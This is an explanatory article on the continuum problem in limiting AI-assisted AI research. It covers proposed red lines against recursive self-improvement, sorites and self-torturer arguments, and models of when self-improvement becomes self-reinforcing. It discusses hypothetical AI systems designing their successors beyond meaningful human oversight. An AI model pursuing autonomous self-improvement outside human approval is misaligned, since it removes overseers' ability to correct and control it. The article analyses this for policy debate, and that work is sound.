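# The continuum problem and salami-slicing around lines on AI-assisted research

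## AI help in AI research, and the lines proposed to limit it

The continuum problem is a difficulty in restricting the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Such use ranges, in small steps, from a program that finishes a line of code to a hypothetical system that designs its own successor with no human involvement. A rule against it needs a line somewhere on that range. Critics object that any line would be arbitrary, and that developers would stay just below it or cross it in steps too small to trigger the rule. Crossing it in small steps is usually called salami-slicing.

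The problem became practical in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both published figures on how much of their own research they hand to AI, while scientists, campaigners and two members of the US Congress called for limits.

AI research assistance is any use of AI systems in building or improving AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is a narrower term for a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. The loop is "full" when no human takes a meaningful part in it. The mathematician Irving John Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

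Companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" differently. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some apply it whenever AI feeds into improving models, and others only when AI makes the improvements fully autonomously. Because the definitions differ, statements that seem to conflict can all be true. Common Dreams' *AI Hacking Is Not the Scariest Part About Anthropic's Claude Mythos* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who spoke in 2025 of "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, who announced in January 2026 that the process "has begun". But BOL News reported in September that OpenAI has also said fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today, and that Anthropic has said its systems cannot yet build their successors independently. John Thickstun, a computer scientist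 at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the next.

### From finishing a line to designing a successor

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI systems can do part of any of these. The following examples are invented but ordinary tasks, arranged roughly by how much of the work people hand over.

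Code completion is at the low end of the continuum. A researcher types the opening of a function that loads training data, the model proposes the next few lines, and she accepts or rejects them.

At the next level of help, AI writes whole code changes. The researcher describes a fault, such as a training run that crashes whenever it restarts from a saved copy. A coding agent, an AI system that can use tools and take actions by itself, looks for the cause, edits several files, runs the tests and submits the result. A person reviews the change and merges it into the shared code.

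Researchers hand more over to AI when they let it run experiments. A large experiment uses many machines at once, and someone has to divide the work among them and watch for signs of failure, sometimes intervening on a hunch. An agent might watch a run overnight and restart machines that drop out. Chan and colleagues found limited data on how well AI systems do this.

After the runs end, an AI system can help analyze the results. For example, it can take the logs of fifty runs with different settings, draw the charts, and identify a pattern that holds across the runs. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems already help with such analysis.

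Choosing what to try next is a bigger step, because the AI system now influences where the research goes. For example, a team with two proposed changes to its training method and enough computing power to test only one might ask an AI system which to try. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and others in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

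At the top of the continuum, an AI system receives a budget of computing power and an instruction to produce a better model, and does everything else itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this "no-human-involved AI R&D". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, by akiranin, quotes an essay in which Clark put the chance that this happens by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

Real laboratories work at several of these stages at once. A team may let an agent analyse results while it still writes its most delicate code by hand. The human part can also shrink gradually within a single stage. For example, a reviewer may start by reading every line of a change, then skim it, then look only at changes that fail a test. Chan and colleagues expect people's work to shift towards checking that AI systems have designed and run the experiments correctly.

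### How far the companies have climbed

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure had passed 90% by November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which describes Anthropic's stock-market filing. The institute campaigns against Anthropic's course. The share of code written by AI has grown more slowly at Google. Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* puts it at over 25% of new code in 2024, and Chan and colleagues cite 50% from Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2026.

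The share of code a model writes doesn't measure its share of the research, because a model could write nearly every line while people made every important decision. Anthropic also measures a greater degree of AI involvement, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. To lead a task, according to Fortune, Claude must be able to complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", still under human supervision.

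OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction and with people still setting the priorities. OpenAI also charted how much its median researcher spends on AI each day. According to Willison (2026), the chart shows daily spending close to zero in February, about $50 in April and $150 in June, and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the late jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

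These are the companies' own measures, and each company chose what to count. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude leads. The closest thing to an outside check is a November report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, but it concerns the speed of progress at Anthropic more than the division of labour. Anthropic commissioned the report and, as Salvaggio notes, redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. The exact percentages therefore call for some caution, but the trend is harder to doubt because three competing companies report it using different measures.

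The climb has also been quick enough to make informed opinions outdated. In 2025 Ege Erdil, co-founder of a start-up that builds training data for automating software work, told the publication Transformer that the field was "very far" from models that could do fairly simple software engineering on their own. That is no longer true, though it would be hard to name the month when it changed.

### Who wants a line, and where

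People who want a limit worry mostly about speed and oversight. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research estimates that the top human researchers behind the biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits". A company with an AI system as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies. Transformer reports estimates, drawn from interviews with AI researchers, that progress would speed up by a factor of two to 20. Chan and colleagues add that automated research could be harder for people to understand and might leave fewer people to check it, although AI tools could also make checking easier.

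The best-known line dates from March 2024, when Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Signatories of the resulting statement included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) ruled out any AI that would be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", and counted the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities" as improvement. Taken literally, "be able to" puts the line at what a system could do, whether or not its owners ever let it. A human must both approve and assist, but the statement does not specify how much assistance is enough. A laboratory whose staff sign off on each new model and do a little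 of the work would seem to be permitted.

Later appeals changed the wording. The World Economic Forum (2025) gave "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line, which covers copying but not improvement. In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, organised by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urged governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. One of the organisers' examples is a ban on systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". They credit this to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but they drop the requirement of human assistance, so authorization alone might be enough. They also add the word "significantly", which allows small improvements. The organisers endorse no particular line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

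Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, went further in September 2026 and called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. According to BOL News, which paraphrases him without quoting him, his position is that AI systems should not independently develop more capable successors if doing so could take them beyond meaningful human oversight. Under that wording, one would have to interpret both "independently" and "meaningful" to tell whether a laboratory had crossed the line.

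Others asked for something looser than a ban. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, followed the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, in urging countries to make companies "limit" their use of recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, did not say how much use the limit would allow. In November the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wanted Anthropic to stop its "drive" for self-improvement altogether and to push for a law that binds its competitors. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a waiting period before a powerful new model may help build its successors.

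The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would instead permanently ban a kind of system, however it is developed. Sanders and Casar changed the definition of that system before Congress had debated the bill. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, issued when they announced the bill on September 3, defined superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could disempower humanity. When they introduced the bill on September 23, the first half of the definition covered AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to the release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system that only equals human performance would fall under the first wording but not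 the second.

Casar said that the bill would also immediately halt certain dangerous capabilities, among them "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". That description presumably leaves AI that develops new AI alongside humans lawful. The bill would in any case pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules in place. Its penalties, up to 20 years in prison for individuals, extend to attempts to circumvent the prohibitions. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

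Not everyone wants a line. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose remarks Willison (2026) reprinted in June, would rather open up self-improvement and "democratize it as much as possible". He argues that restrictions that leave the leading company free to use its best model widen the power gap between it and everyone else. Amodei thinks completely stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might develop the technology first and the benefits of AI are large. Some people who responded online to Bengio's call doubted that governments could enforce a ban without monitoring training systems and computing infrastructure worldwide.

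The continuum objection differs from all of these because even someone who shares all of Bengio's fears can raise it. A commenter on the Global Call for AI Red Lines pointed out that AI laboratories already use AI throughout their research, to write code, help with hardware design and evaluate models, so a ban on all such help would outlaw current practice. If the ban covered only full autonomy, a laboratory could keep one person in the loop to rubber-stamp the AI's decisions, and an intelligence explosion might hardly slow down. The remaining option is to measure how autonomous a laboratory's research is and draw the line at "only somewhat autonomous", which has no obvious boundary. The commenter doubted that even a robust threshold would do more than delay superintelligence.

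Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, raised a related worry about Amodei's proposal, telling Common Dreams that it would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line". The commenter suggested leaving research methods unrestricted and basing the line on a benchmark of what AI agents can do in long real-world tasks, such as running a small business. But benchmark scores also rise in small steps, and somebody would still have to choose the cutoff score.

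## The sorites argument against any line

Choosing a cutoff on a scale that rises in small steps is an old problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025), the Greek philosopher Eubulides usually gets the credit for formulating it first, in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap, so it seems to follow that no number of grains makes a heap. The name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for heap. Any sorites argument has the same form: no single small step makes the difference, so no number of small steps does.

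### A hundred tasks

Suppose a laboratory's research consists of 100 tasks of about equal weight, and it can hand them to AI one at a time. The list starts with code completion and ends with deciding what to research next. Let P(n) stand for "the laboratory may hand over n tasks", where "may" means that a sensible rule would allow it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. P(0). The laboratory may hand over no tasks.
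2. For every n from 0 to 99, if P(n), then P(n + 1). One more task never makes the difference.
3. Therefore P(100). The laboratory may hand over everything.

Premise 2 combines 100 conditional statements: if the laboratory may hand over 0 tasks, it may hand over 1; if 1, then 2; and so on up to 100. Each conditional advances the argument by one logically valid step, using modus ponens, the rule that B follows from "A" and "if A, then B".

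Premise 2 relies on a property that philosophers call tolerance. A word is tolerant if a very small change never turns a case the word applies to into one it doesn't. The premise is attractive here because, if a laboratory is safe when AI does 57 of its tasks, it is hard to see how letting AI draw the charts as well could make it dangerous.

A sorites argument produces a paradox only if the word clearly applies at the start of the series and clearly fails to apply at the end. People disagree about whether it fails to apply at the end of this series. Jeremy Howard, who wants to open up self-improvement, could accept that a laboratory may hand over everything. He would then face no paradox, but the hundred steps would add nothing to whatever other reasons he has for accepting it. Yoshua Bengio, who wants to ban fully autonomous self-improvement, thinks the conclusion is false. Since the argument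 is valid and he presumably accepts premise 1, he has to reject premise 2, and the argument gives him no reason to change his mind about the conclusion.

The argument also runs backwards, from the claim that the laboratory may not hand over all 100 tasks. If 100 are too many, so are 99, because one task never makes the difference, and if 99 are too many, so are 98. After 99 such steps, even one task is too many, and code completion is forbidden. After one more step, the laboratory may not do research even without AI.

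This reversed argument needs no new premise, because "if P(n), then P(n + 1)" is logically equivalent to "if not P(n + 1), then not P(n)". Anyone who relies on tolerance to defend the next step towards automation has therefore accepted the premise an opponent needs to argue for banning the first step. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* reports that ancient writers knew these arguments come in pairs, one adding and one subtracting. Accepting both leads to contradiction, and the reasoning gives no grounds for favouring either. The sorites therefore has no force as an argument against restricting AI research assistance, since it would work equally well against permitting any.

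According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, the logician George Boolos gave another reason to distrust premises of this kind, which is that they imply more than the modest comparisons between neighbours that make them attractive. In the laboratory's case, premise 2 by itself implies that if handing over nothing is permissible, so is handing over everything. Few people would accept that if asked directly.

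Rejecting premise 2 raises another problem, though. If P(0) is true, P(100) is false, and every statement in between is either true or false, then there must be a maximum number of tasks the laboratory may hand over. Perhaps 61 is acceptable and 62 is not. Most people find such a sharp cutoff about as hard to believe as the paradox itself, and theories of vagueness are largely attempts to deal with this problem.

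### Where the premise fails

Timothy Williamson accepts the sharp cutoff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Vague words have exact boundaries, which depend on the whole pattern of how people use them, but nobody can survey that pattern or calculate the boundaries from it. On this view, exactly one of the 100 conditionals is false. If 61 is the last acceptable number, the false conditional is the one that leads from 61 to 62, and no amount of inquiry would reveal this.

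Williamson adds that knowledge of such matters needs a margin for error, so a person can know that n tasks are acceptable only if n + 1 are acceptable too. A regulator who permits only what she knows to be acceptable will therefore always stop short of the last acceptable number. If a company then complains, correctly, that one more task would have done no harm, it has not shown that she put the line in the wrong place. Even supporters of the theory admit that it is hard to believe. Critics add that if the boundary is unknowable, nobody could recognise the rule by which usage supposedly determines it.

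In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), Kit Fine locates the problem in the meaning of vague words. He reasons that making a vague sentence more precise should preserve any truth value it already has, so a sentence that could equally well be made true or false is so far neither. Suppose ordinary usage settles that handing over 5 tasks is acceptable and handing over 95 is not, but allows a cutoff anywhere from 40 to 70. "The laboratory may hand over 50 tasks" is true if the cutoff is 60 and false if it is 45, so until a cutoff is chosen it is neither.

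Premise 2, however, is false on every exact version, because each one has a cutoff somewhere. Supervaluationists, the philosophers who take this approach, therefore count the premise as false. They accept that there is a last acceptable number but deny that any particular number is the last one. Critics find it strange that the statement "there is a last acceptable number" could be true when no instance of it is.

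The strangeness matters less to a legislature than the freedom the theory leaves it. A cutoff at 50 contradicts nothing in what people already mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on vagueness, the truth cannot settle the choice, so people judge a stipulated cutoff by its simplicity, its usefulness and how well it preserves the clear cases. A cutoff at 95 would need a better defence than one at 50, because it would reclassify a case that is already clear from usage.

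Degree theorists replace the choice between true and false with a scale from 0 to 1. As an illustration, let the truth of P(n) fall evenly, from 1 for P(0) through 0.99 for P(1) and 0.5 for P(50) to 0 for P(100). In a standard logic of this kind, which goes back to Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional loses as much truth as there is drop between its two halves:

truth of "if P(n), then P(n + 1)" = 1 − (truth of P(n) − truth of P(n + 1)) = 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

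Each of the 100 conditionals is thus true to degree 0.99, which explains why each seems safe to accept. But each use of modus ponens can lower the degree of truth by another 0.01, and a hundred uses lower it from 1 to 0, so the conclusion is wholly false. Degree theorists disagree about how to describe the failure. Some say the argument is valid but its premises are not all fully true. Machina proposed instead, in 1976, that the conclusion of a valid argument should never be less true than its least true premise. By that test this argument is invalid, because its premises are all true to at least degree 0.99 and its conclusion is true to degree 0.

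Critics doubt that all cases fit on one scale. A person looking at two reddish patches that differ in hue and brightness may be unable to say which is redder. Laboratories can be just as hard to compare, since one might let AI write all its code while people choose every experiment, and another might do the reverse. Someone would have to decide how much coding counts relative to choosing experiments before anyone could say which laboratory had automated more, and the list of 100 equal tasks hides that decision.

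Diana Raffman explained in 1994 why people believe the faulty premise. An inspector might follow the laboratory as it hands over its tasks, approving each one until the 63rd, when she objects that this is too much. If someone asks her again about 62 or 61, she will tend to call those too much as well, although she approved them a moment ago. Raffman calls this "backward spread". The inspector never places two neighbours on opposite sides of a line while she judges them in the same frame of mind. People do treat neighbours alike when they compare them as a pair, and they mistake this for the false premise that a single cutoff can never fall between neighbours. Critics object that this explains the inspector's psychology but does not resolve the paradox about the numbers.

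Raffman later developed a different theory that does not rely on changes of context. She now holds that a vague word has several permissible stopping places, and that which one a speaker uses is arbitrary. Two competent speakers going down through the ages of ballerinas might stop calling them old at different points, one at 33 and the other at 32, without either making a mistake. Tolerance is false for every speaker, because each must stop somewhere and so has a last case.

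A few philosophers, including Peter Unger, accept that the argument is sound and conclude that there are no heaps. This view would be of little help to an opponent of restrictions. Unger holds that neither "rich" nor "poor" applies to anything. By the same reasoning, neither "dangerous" nor "safe" would apply to anything, so the opponent could not call his laboratory safe.

### Four claims in one objection

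People who raise the continuum objection tend to make four claims together: nature contains no sharp boundary, so any exact line is arbitrary, so it is unjustified, and nobody could enforce it anyway. The sorites supports these claims to very different degrees.

The sorites argument does not establish that nature contains no sharp boundary. Williamson accepts everything that makes the paradox puzzling and still believes in sharp boundaries. A vague word can also describe a process that has an exact turning point. "Hot" is vague, but at a given pressure water boils at a definite temperature. Whether the growth of AI capability has such a turning point depends on how progress responds to automation, and no one could settle that by analyzing the word "automated".

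The sorites argument supports the claim that any exact line is arbitrary, but only in a limited sense. Nobody can give a reason for allowing 50 tasks that would not also be a reason for allowing 51. The University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) similarly observes, before turning to the climate, that there may be scientific or other reasons for choosing roughly a certain number, but that they are often too vague to forbid a small increase or decrease. Such reasons can still be strong. They might decisively rule out 5 and 95 while leaving everything between 40 and 70 open. "Arbitrary" often suggests that a decision had no reasons behind it, and the sorites does not support that claim.

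To show that an arbitrary line is unjustified, a critic needs the further premise that a rule must have a reason for every pair of neighbouring cases it separates. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman, 2012) contains an example that makes this premise look doubtful, although the paper uses it for another purpose. A person wants to buy milk on the way home, and seven shops on the route sell it. He has no reason to prefer the third shop to the fourth, and if he waited for such a reason, he would come home without milk. But he does have a reason to stop at one of the shops, and nobody would call his choice unjustified if he stopped at the third.

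The comparison has a limit, because the other shops have no complaint against him, whereas a company that hands over 51 tasks under a limit of 50 may be penalised for conduct hardly worse than its neighbour's. That is a serious complaint about fairness, and the law has its own ways of answering it. But the complaint depends on a view of what governments owe to those they punish, which the sorites argument doesn't provide.

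Whether a line is arbitrary has little to do with whether anyone can enforce it. A limit of 50 tasks is arbitrary, but inspectors could apply it easily if they could count the tasks. "Meaningful human oversight", the sort of wording that Bengio favours, is much closer to what people worry about, but inspectors would find it harder to apply. The trouble with the limit of 50 is that a company could change the count by describing three tasks as one or dividing one into three. How companies respond to a limit, and whether regulators can keep up with them, are empirical questions.

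### The self-torturer

A critic who gives up tolerance can still object. Even if some number of tasks is too many, a laboratory that decides about one task at a time may find each time that the next one is worth handing over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* explains that philosophers speak of a dynamic choice problem when each choice in a series seems to serve a person's concerns well but the series as a whole does not.

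Quinn devised the best-known case in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. *Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) describes a device with 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, and the man cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Settings far apart feel very different, and the highest are excruciating. Once a week he may compare all the settings, but he must then return to his own and decide whether to go up by one. Each increase earns him $10,000, the sum given in The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009), but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

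At every setting he seems to have an excellent reason to go up, because he gets $10,000 for an increase in pain that he cannot notice. If he always goes up, he ends at setting 1,000 with $10 million and in agony, and would gladly return all the money to be at 0 again. His preferences are circular, since he prefers each setting to the one before it but also prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn thought that most people resemble him. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes a passage in which Quinn mentions eating, smoking and idleness, where one more bite, puff or idle moment does no visible harm but very many do.

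This looks like another sorites argument, with "unbearable" as the vague word. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is more than that, because at each step the man has to decide whether a little more pain is worth the money, and he could be puzzled about that trade even if he had no interest in where "unbearable" begins. Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that their way of separating the two puzzles fails for the self-torturer himself and for most everyday projects. If he is right, the practical puzzle gives an opponent of lines no argument beyond the one from tolerance, which has already failed.

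One way out is to look for the step at which the man should refuse. Standard rational choice theory requires preferences that don't run in circles, so on that theory at least one of his choices must be a mistake. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, whose argument Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, let him try the settings many times in different orders and describe each one. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time. That would be evidence of a real difference in pain, even though he can't feel it when he compares the two directly. By adding up such differences, he should eventually find a step where the extra pain outweighs the payment.

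Quinn had hoped for increases too small to detect even by comparing neighbouring settings with a third. Tenenbaum and Raffman show that this is impossible. If no such comparison could tell two neighbours apart, then setting 0 would be indistinguishable from 1, hence from 2, and in the end from 1,000. Some neighbours must therefore differ detectably when each is compared with a more distant setting. This suggests that a laboratory could compare its work with a fixed point in the past as well as with last month, when the share that AI did was probably almost the same.

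*Do we have Vague Projects? (2016)*, a blog post, objects more simply that the man's interest in avoiding pain is graded, so each bit of pain counts for something. If so, when the pain of all 1,000 steps together outweighs $10 million, the pain of the average step outweighs the $10,000 it brings, and at least one step is not worth taking. This calculation assumes that the badness of the whole is the sum of the badness of the steps.

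Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that a person must value the steps in this way. They imagine Barry, whose bad back hurts about as much as one of the higher settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and he can trust them never to repeat the offer. Surely he may accept, yet he should refuse if one step up from that level is a bad bargain in itself. They conclude that whether to take a step depends on whether it belongs to a series.

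Their own account starts from what they call vague projects, which are aims, such as writing a book, that no particular action completes. A writer must work on many days, but no single hour is essential, so she can read the newspaper this afternoon and still finish the book. If she reads it every afternoon, she won't finish. Her conduct over the year can then be irrational even though no single afternoon's choice was. The self-torturer has two such projects, a life fairly free of pain and a decent sum of money. To be rational, he must achieve both acceptably, so he may rationally stop at settings where one more step would still look worthwhile.

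### Whether to fix the stopping point in advance

Quinn advised choosing an acceptable stopping point beforehand and sticking to it. Chrisoula Andreou, in *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, points out that the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality rules this out, because it forbids a person to pass up something he would prefer, all things considered. Suppose the self-torturer plans to stop at setting 25 but, when he gets there, prefers 26, which is still available. According to the theory he must go on, and the same will hold at 26. Following Quinn's advice therefore means giving up part of that theory.

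Michael Bratman tried to show why the man should keep to his plan to stop at 25. If he abandoned it, he would probably go all the way to the top, because after dropping one decision to stop he would have little reason to expect that he would keep another. He would regret going on, so he should stop at 25, even though 26 would have served equally well. Duncan MacIntosh would let him pick the number at random from a roughly safe range.

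Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that rationality requires either version. If the man plans to stop at 25, goes on to 26 and stops there, he has more money and an acceptable level of pain. They see nothing irrational in that. People who browse the web before finishing a memo seldom choose the exact second to stop, but they usually stop in time. On their view, rationality requires only that a person stop at an acceptable point. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both this account and the appeal to plans incomplete.

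Tenenbaum and Raffman grant that a person should keep to his plan if he has good reason to think he will otherwise slide to the end. They deny only that every rational person is in that position. They also stress that their self-torturer knows what each setting involves and fully controls where he stops. An AI laboratory doesn't know what higher levels of AI assistance would involve, and its control over where it stops depends partly on its rivals. Committing to a limit in advance is therefore easier to defend for a laboratory than for Quinn's self-torturer, whether or not one accepts Bratman's general principle.

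### From one chooser to competing companies

Quinn's man suffers from his own mistakes. A company that hands another task to AI gets much of the benefit through faster research and an edge over competitors, while the dangers Bengio fears would fall mostly on other people. The company could go well past the point that is acceptable for everyone and have no regrets on its own account. Derek Parfit's Harmless Torturer (1984) is a closer parallel. A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current for each of a thousand victims. The victims end up in agony, although no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 11*, introduces the puzzle with a person who walks across a forbidden lawn at night. He leaves no visible mark, but the garden would be ruined if everyone did the same.

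Individual resolve is of limited use in such cases. If one torturer doesn't press the button, his victims feel no relief. A company that stops at 40 tasks while a competitor continues to 60 falls behind, and it may do little to reduce the overall danger. Each company might prefer that all of them stop at 40 and still have a reason to continue when it cannot rely on the others. Quinn's man has no such excuse, since he alone controls the dial. For companies, a stopping point would have to bind their competitors too, through an enforced agreement or law.

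The theory for this case is less developed. Game theorists often require a rational strategy to be the best available from every point in a game onwards, a condition called subgame perfection. In a footnote, Tenenbaum and Raffman say their view of the self-torturer amounts to denying this condition for a game with one player. They suspect the condition also fails for games with several players, but do not pursue the question. Their solution therefore can't be applied to an industry without further argument.

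Quinn's puzzle would also remain if the competition ended. Andreou's *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005) argues that even a unified group can ruin its environment by following preferences that are well informed and understandable at each step. By the same reasoning, an international project with no competitors could automate its research one worthwhile task at a time and reach an outcome that none of its members wanted.

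A regulator could do the same. Suppose companies ask her every quarter to let them automate one more task, and each addition would bring a clear benefit for a negligible increase in risk. If she allows the 51st task because it hardly differs from the 50th, the next applicant will use her own reasoning to ask for the 52nd. Bratman would advise her to keep to 50. Tenenbaum and Raffman would reply that she may allow a few more so long as she stops at an acceptable number. But unlike Quinn's man, who can sample every setting each week before he chooses, she cannot order a trial of full automation to find out how bad it is, at least if those who want a ban are right about the danger. She therefore has a reason to set the limit before the requests arrive, and some way below the number at which she expects trouble.

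## Whether assistance and self-improvement have a natural boundary

A regulator who wants to set a limit short of the danger has to assume that the danger begins at some point. Critics of any line doubt this because they see AI's role in research as growing evenly from code completion to the design of successors, with no special point along the way. They would be wrong if AI progress became self-reinforcing beyond a certain point, or if an AI system that plans its own successor differed in kind from one that helps people plan it. Even if neither boundary exists, the steps differ from one another more than they appear to.

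### What each extra share of the work adds

Suppose AI does a share f of a research project s times as fast as people did, while the rest goes at its old pace. If the tasks follow one another, the whole project speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. The denominator is the project's new length divided by its old length. If AI does half of a 100-day project ten times as fast, the project takes 50 + 5 = 55 days, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If AI did its half instantly, the project would still take 50 days, because people would need 50 days for their half.

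When s is very large, AI's part takes almost no time and the formula simplifies to 1/(1 − f). Handing over 50% of the work then doubles the speed. At 80% the project goes five times as fast, at 90% ten times and at 99% a hundred times. Going from 10% to 11% cuts the 100-day project from 90 days to 89. Going from 98% to 99% also saves one day, but it cuts the project from two days to one, which doubles the speed.

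This weakens the premise that one more task never makes the difference. The premise is plausible for the eleventh task out of a hundred but much less so for the ninety-ninth. A critic can defend the premise by taking smaller steps, since going from 98% to 98.1% raises the speed-up only from 50 to about 53. The curve keeps getting steeper but has no break, so it doesn't show where to draw a line.

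The steepness also depends on AI being very fast. If AI does its part only ten times as fast as people, going from 98% to 99% raises the speed-up from 8.5 to 9.2, and even complete automation brings it only to 10.

Because f is a share of total research time, it can be much smaller than the share of code that AI writes. Suppose coding takes 30% of a laboratory's research time and AI does nine-tenths of the coding instantly. Then f is 0.27 and research speeds up by a factor of about 1.4. A company can therefore still be on the flat part of the curve when AI writes 90% of its code.

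Nobody knows which tasks will make up the last few per cent. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that AI may not soon be able to negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. But designing new algorithms also seemed one of the jobs safer from automation until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, began doing it.

### When progress would feed itself

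The formula treats the AI system as fixed. In practice faster research produces better AI, which can do more of the research and do it faster. Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences models this loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a "reproduction number" for it. The name recalls epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one further case. His formula is

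R = χa / σ

The recursive gain, a, measures how strongly a small increase in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if none of the benefit were lost. The fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next model is χ (chi), which lies between 0 and 1. This fraction falls if good AI-generated ideas wait months for a reviewer or computing time. The last quantity, σ (sigma), measures how quickly progress gets harder as capability advances.

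Suppose a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of its expected path. It now faces harder problems than it otherwise would, which shrinks the lead. Its better AI also makes its research more productive, which extends the lead after a delay. R compares these two effects. The lead fades over successive generations of models if R is below 1 and grows with each generation if R is above 1. This change in growth happens at exactly 1, regardless of what anyone calls it.

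The change can be hard to see, however. Near the turning point, Burtsev's approximation for how fast the lead grows is

growth rate ≈ vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

Here v is the current pace of progress and τ (tau) is the delay before better AI speeds up research. The growth rate is zero when R is 1 and rises smoothly as R increases. The starting pace and hardness in his simulations make vσ about 0.083 per year, and his delay is half a year. With these values and R at 1.05, the lead grows by about 0.4% a year, which is too slow for any benchmark to detect.

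Progress can also be fast while R is below 1. In the simplest version of the model, extra researchers or computing power raise v without changing R. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the loop feeds itself. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is therefore not enough on its own to establish whether the loop does so.

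Burtsev ran five simulations that differ only in the recursive gain. He places artificial general intelligence (broad competence across many kinds of work) halfway to the limit of today's research approach, and superintelligence 80% of the way there. He set the pace of the simulation without feedback to fit surveys in which experts expected general intelligence around 2050. The highest reproduction numbers below follow from his formula and stated values.

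| Scenario | Highest R | Years to general intelligence | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

In the "smooth scaling" scenario, R never comes near 1, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. In "weak supercriticality", R rises slightly above 1 and drops back well before general intelligence arrives. The arrival dates shift smoothly as the gain increases, even at the point where R first reaches 1. So someone worried mainly about how much time society has to adapt can't treat everything below 1 as safe.

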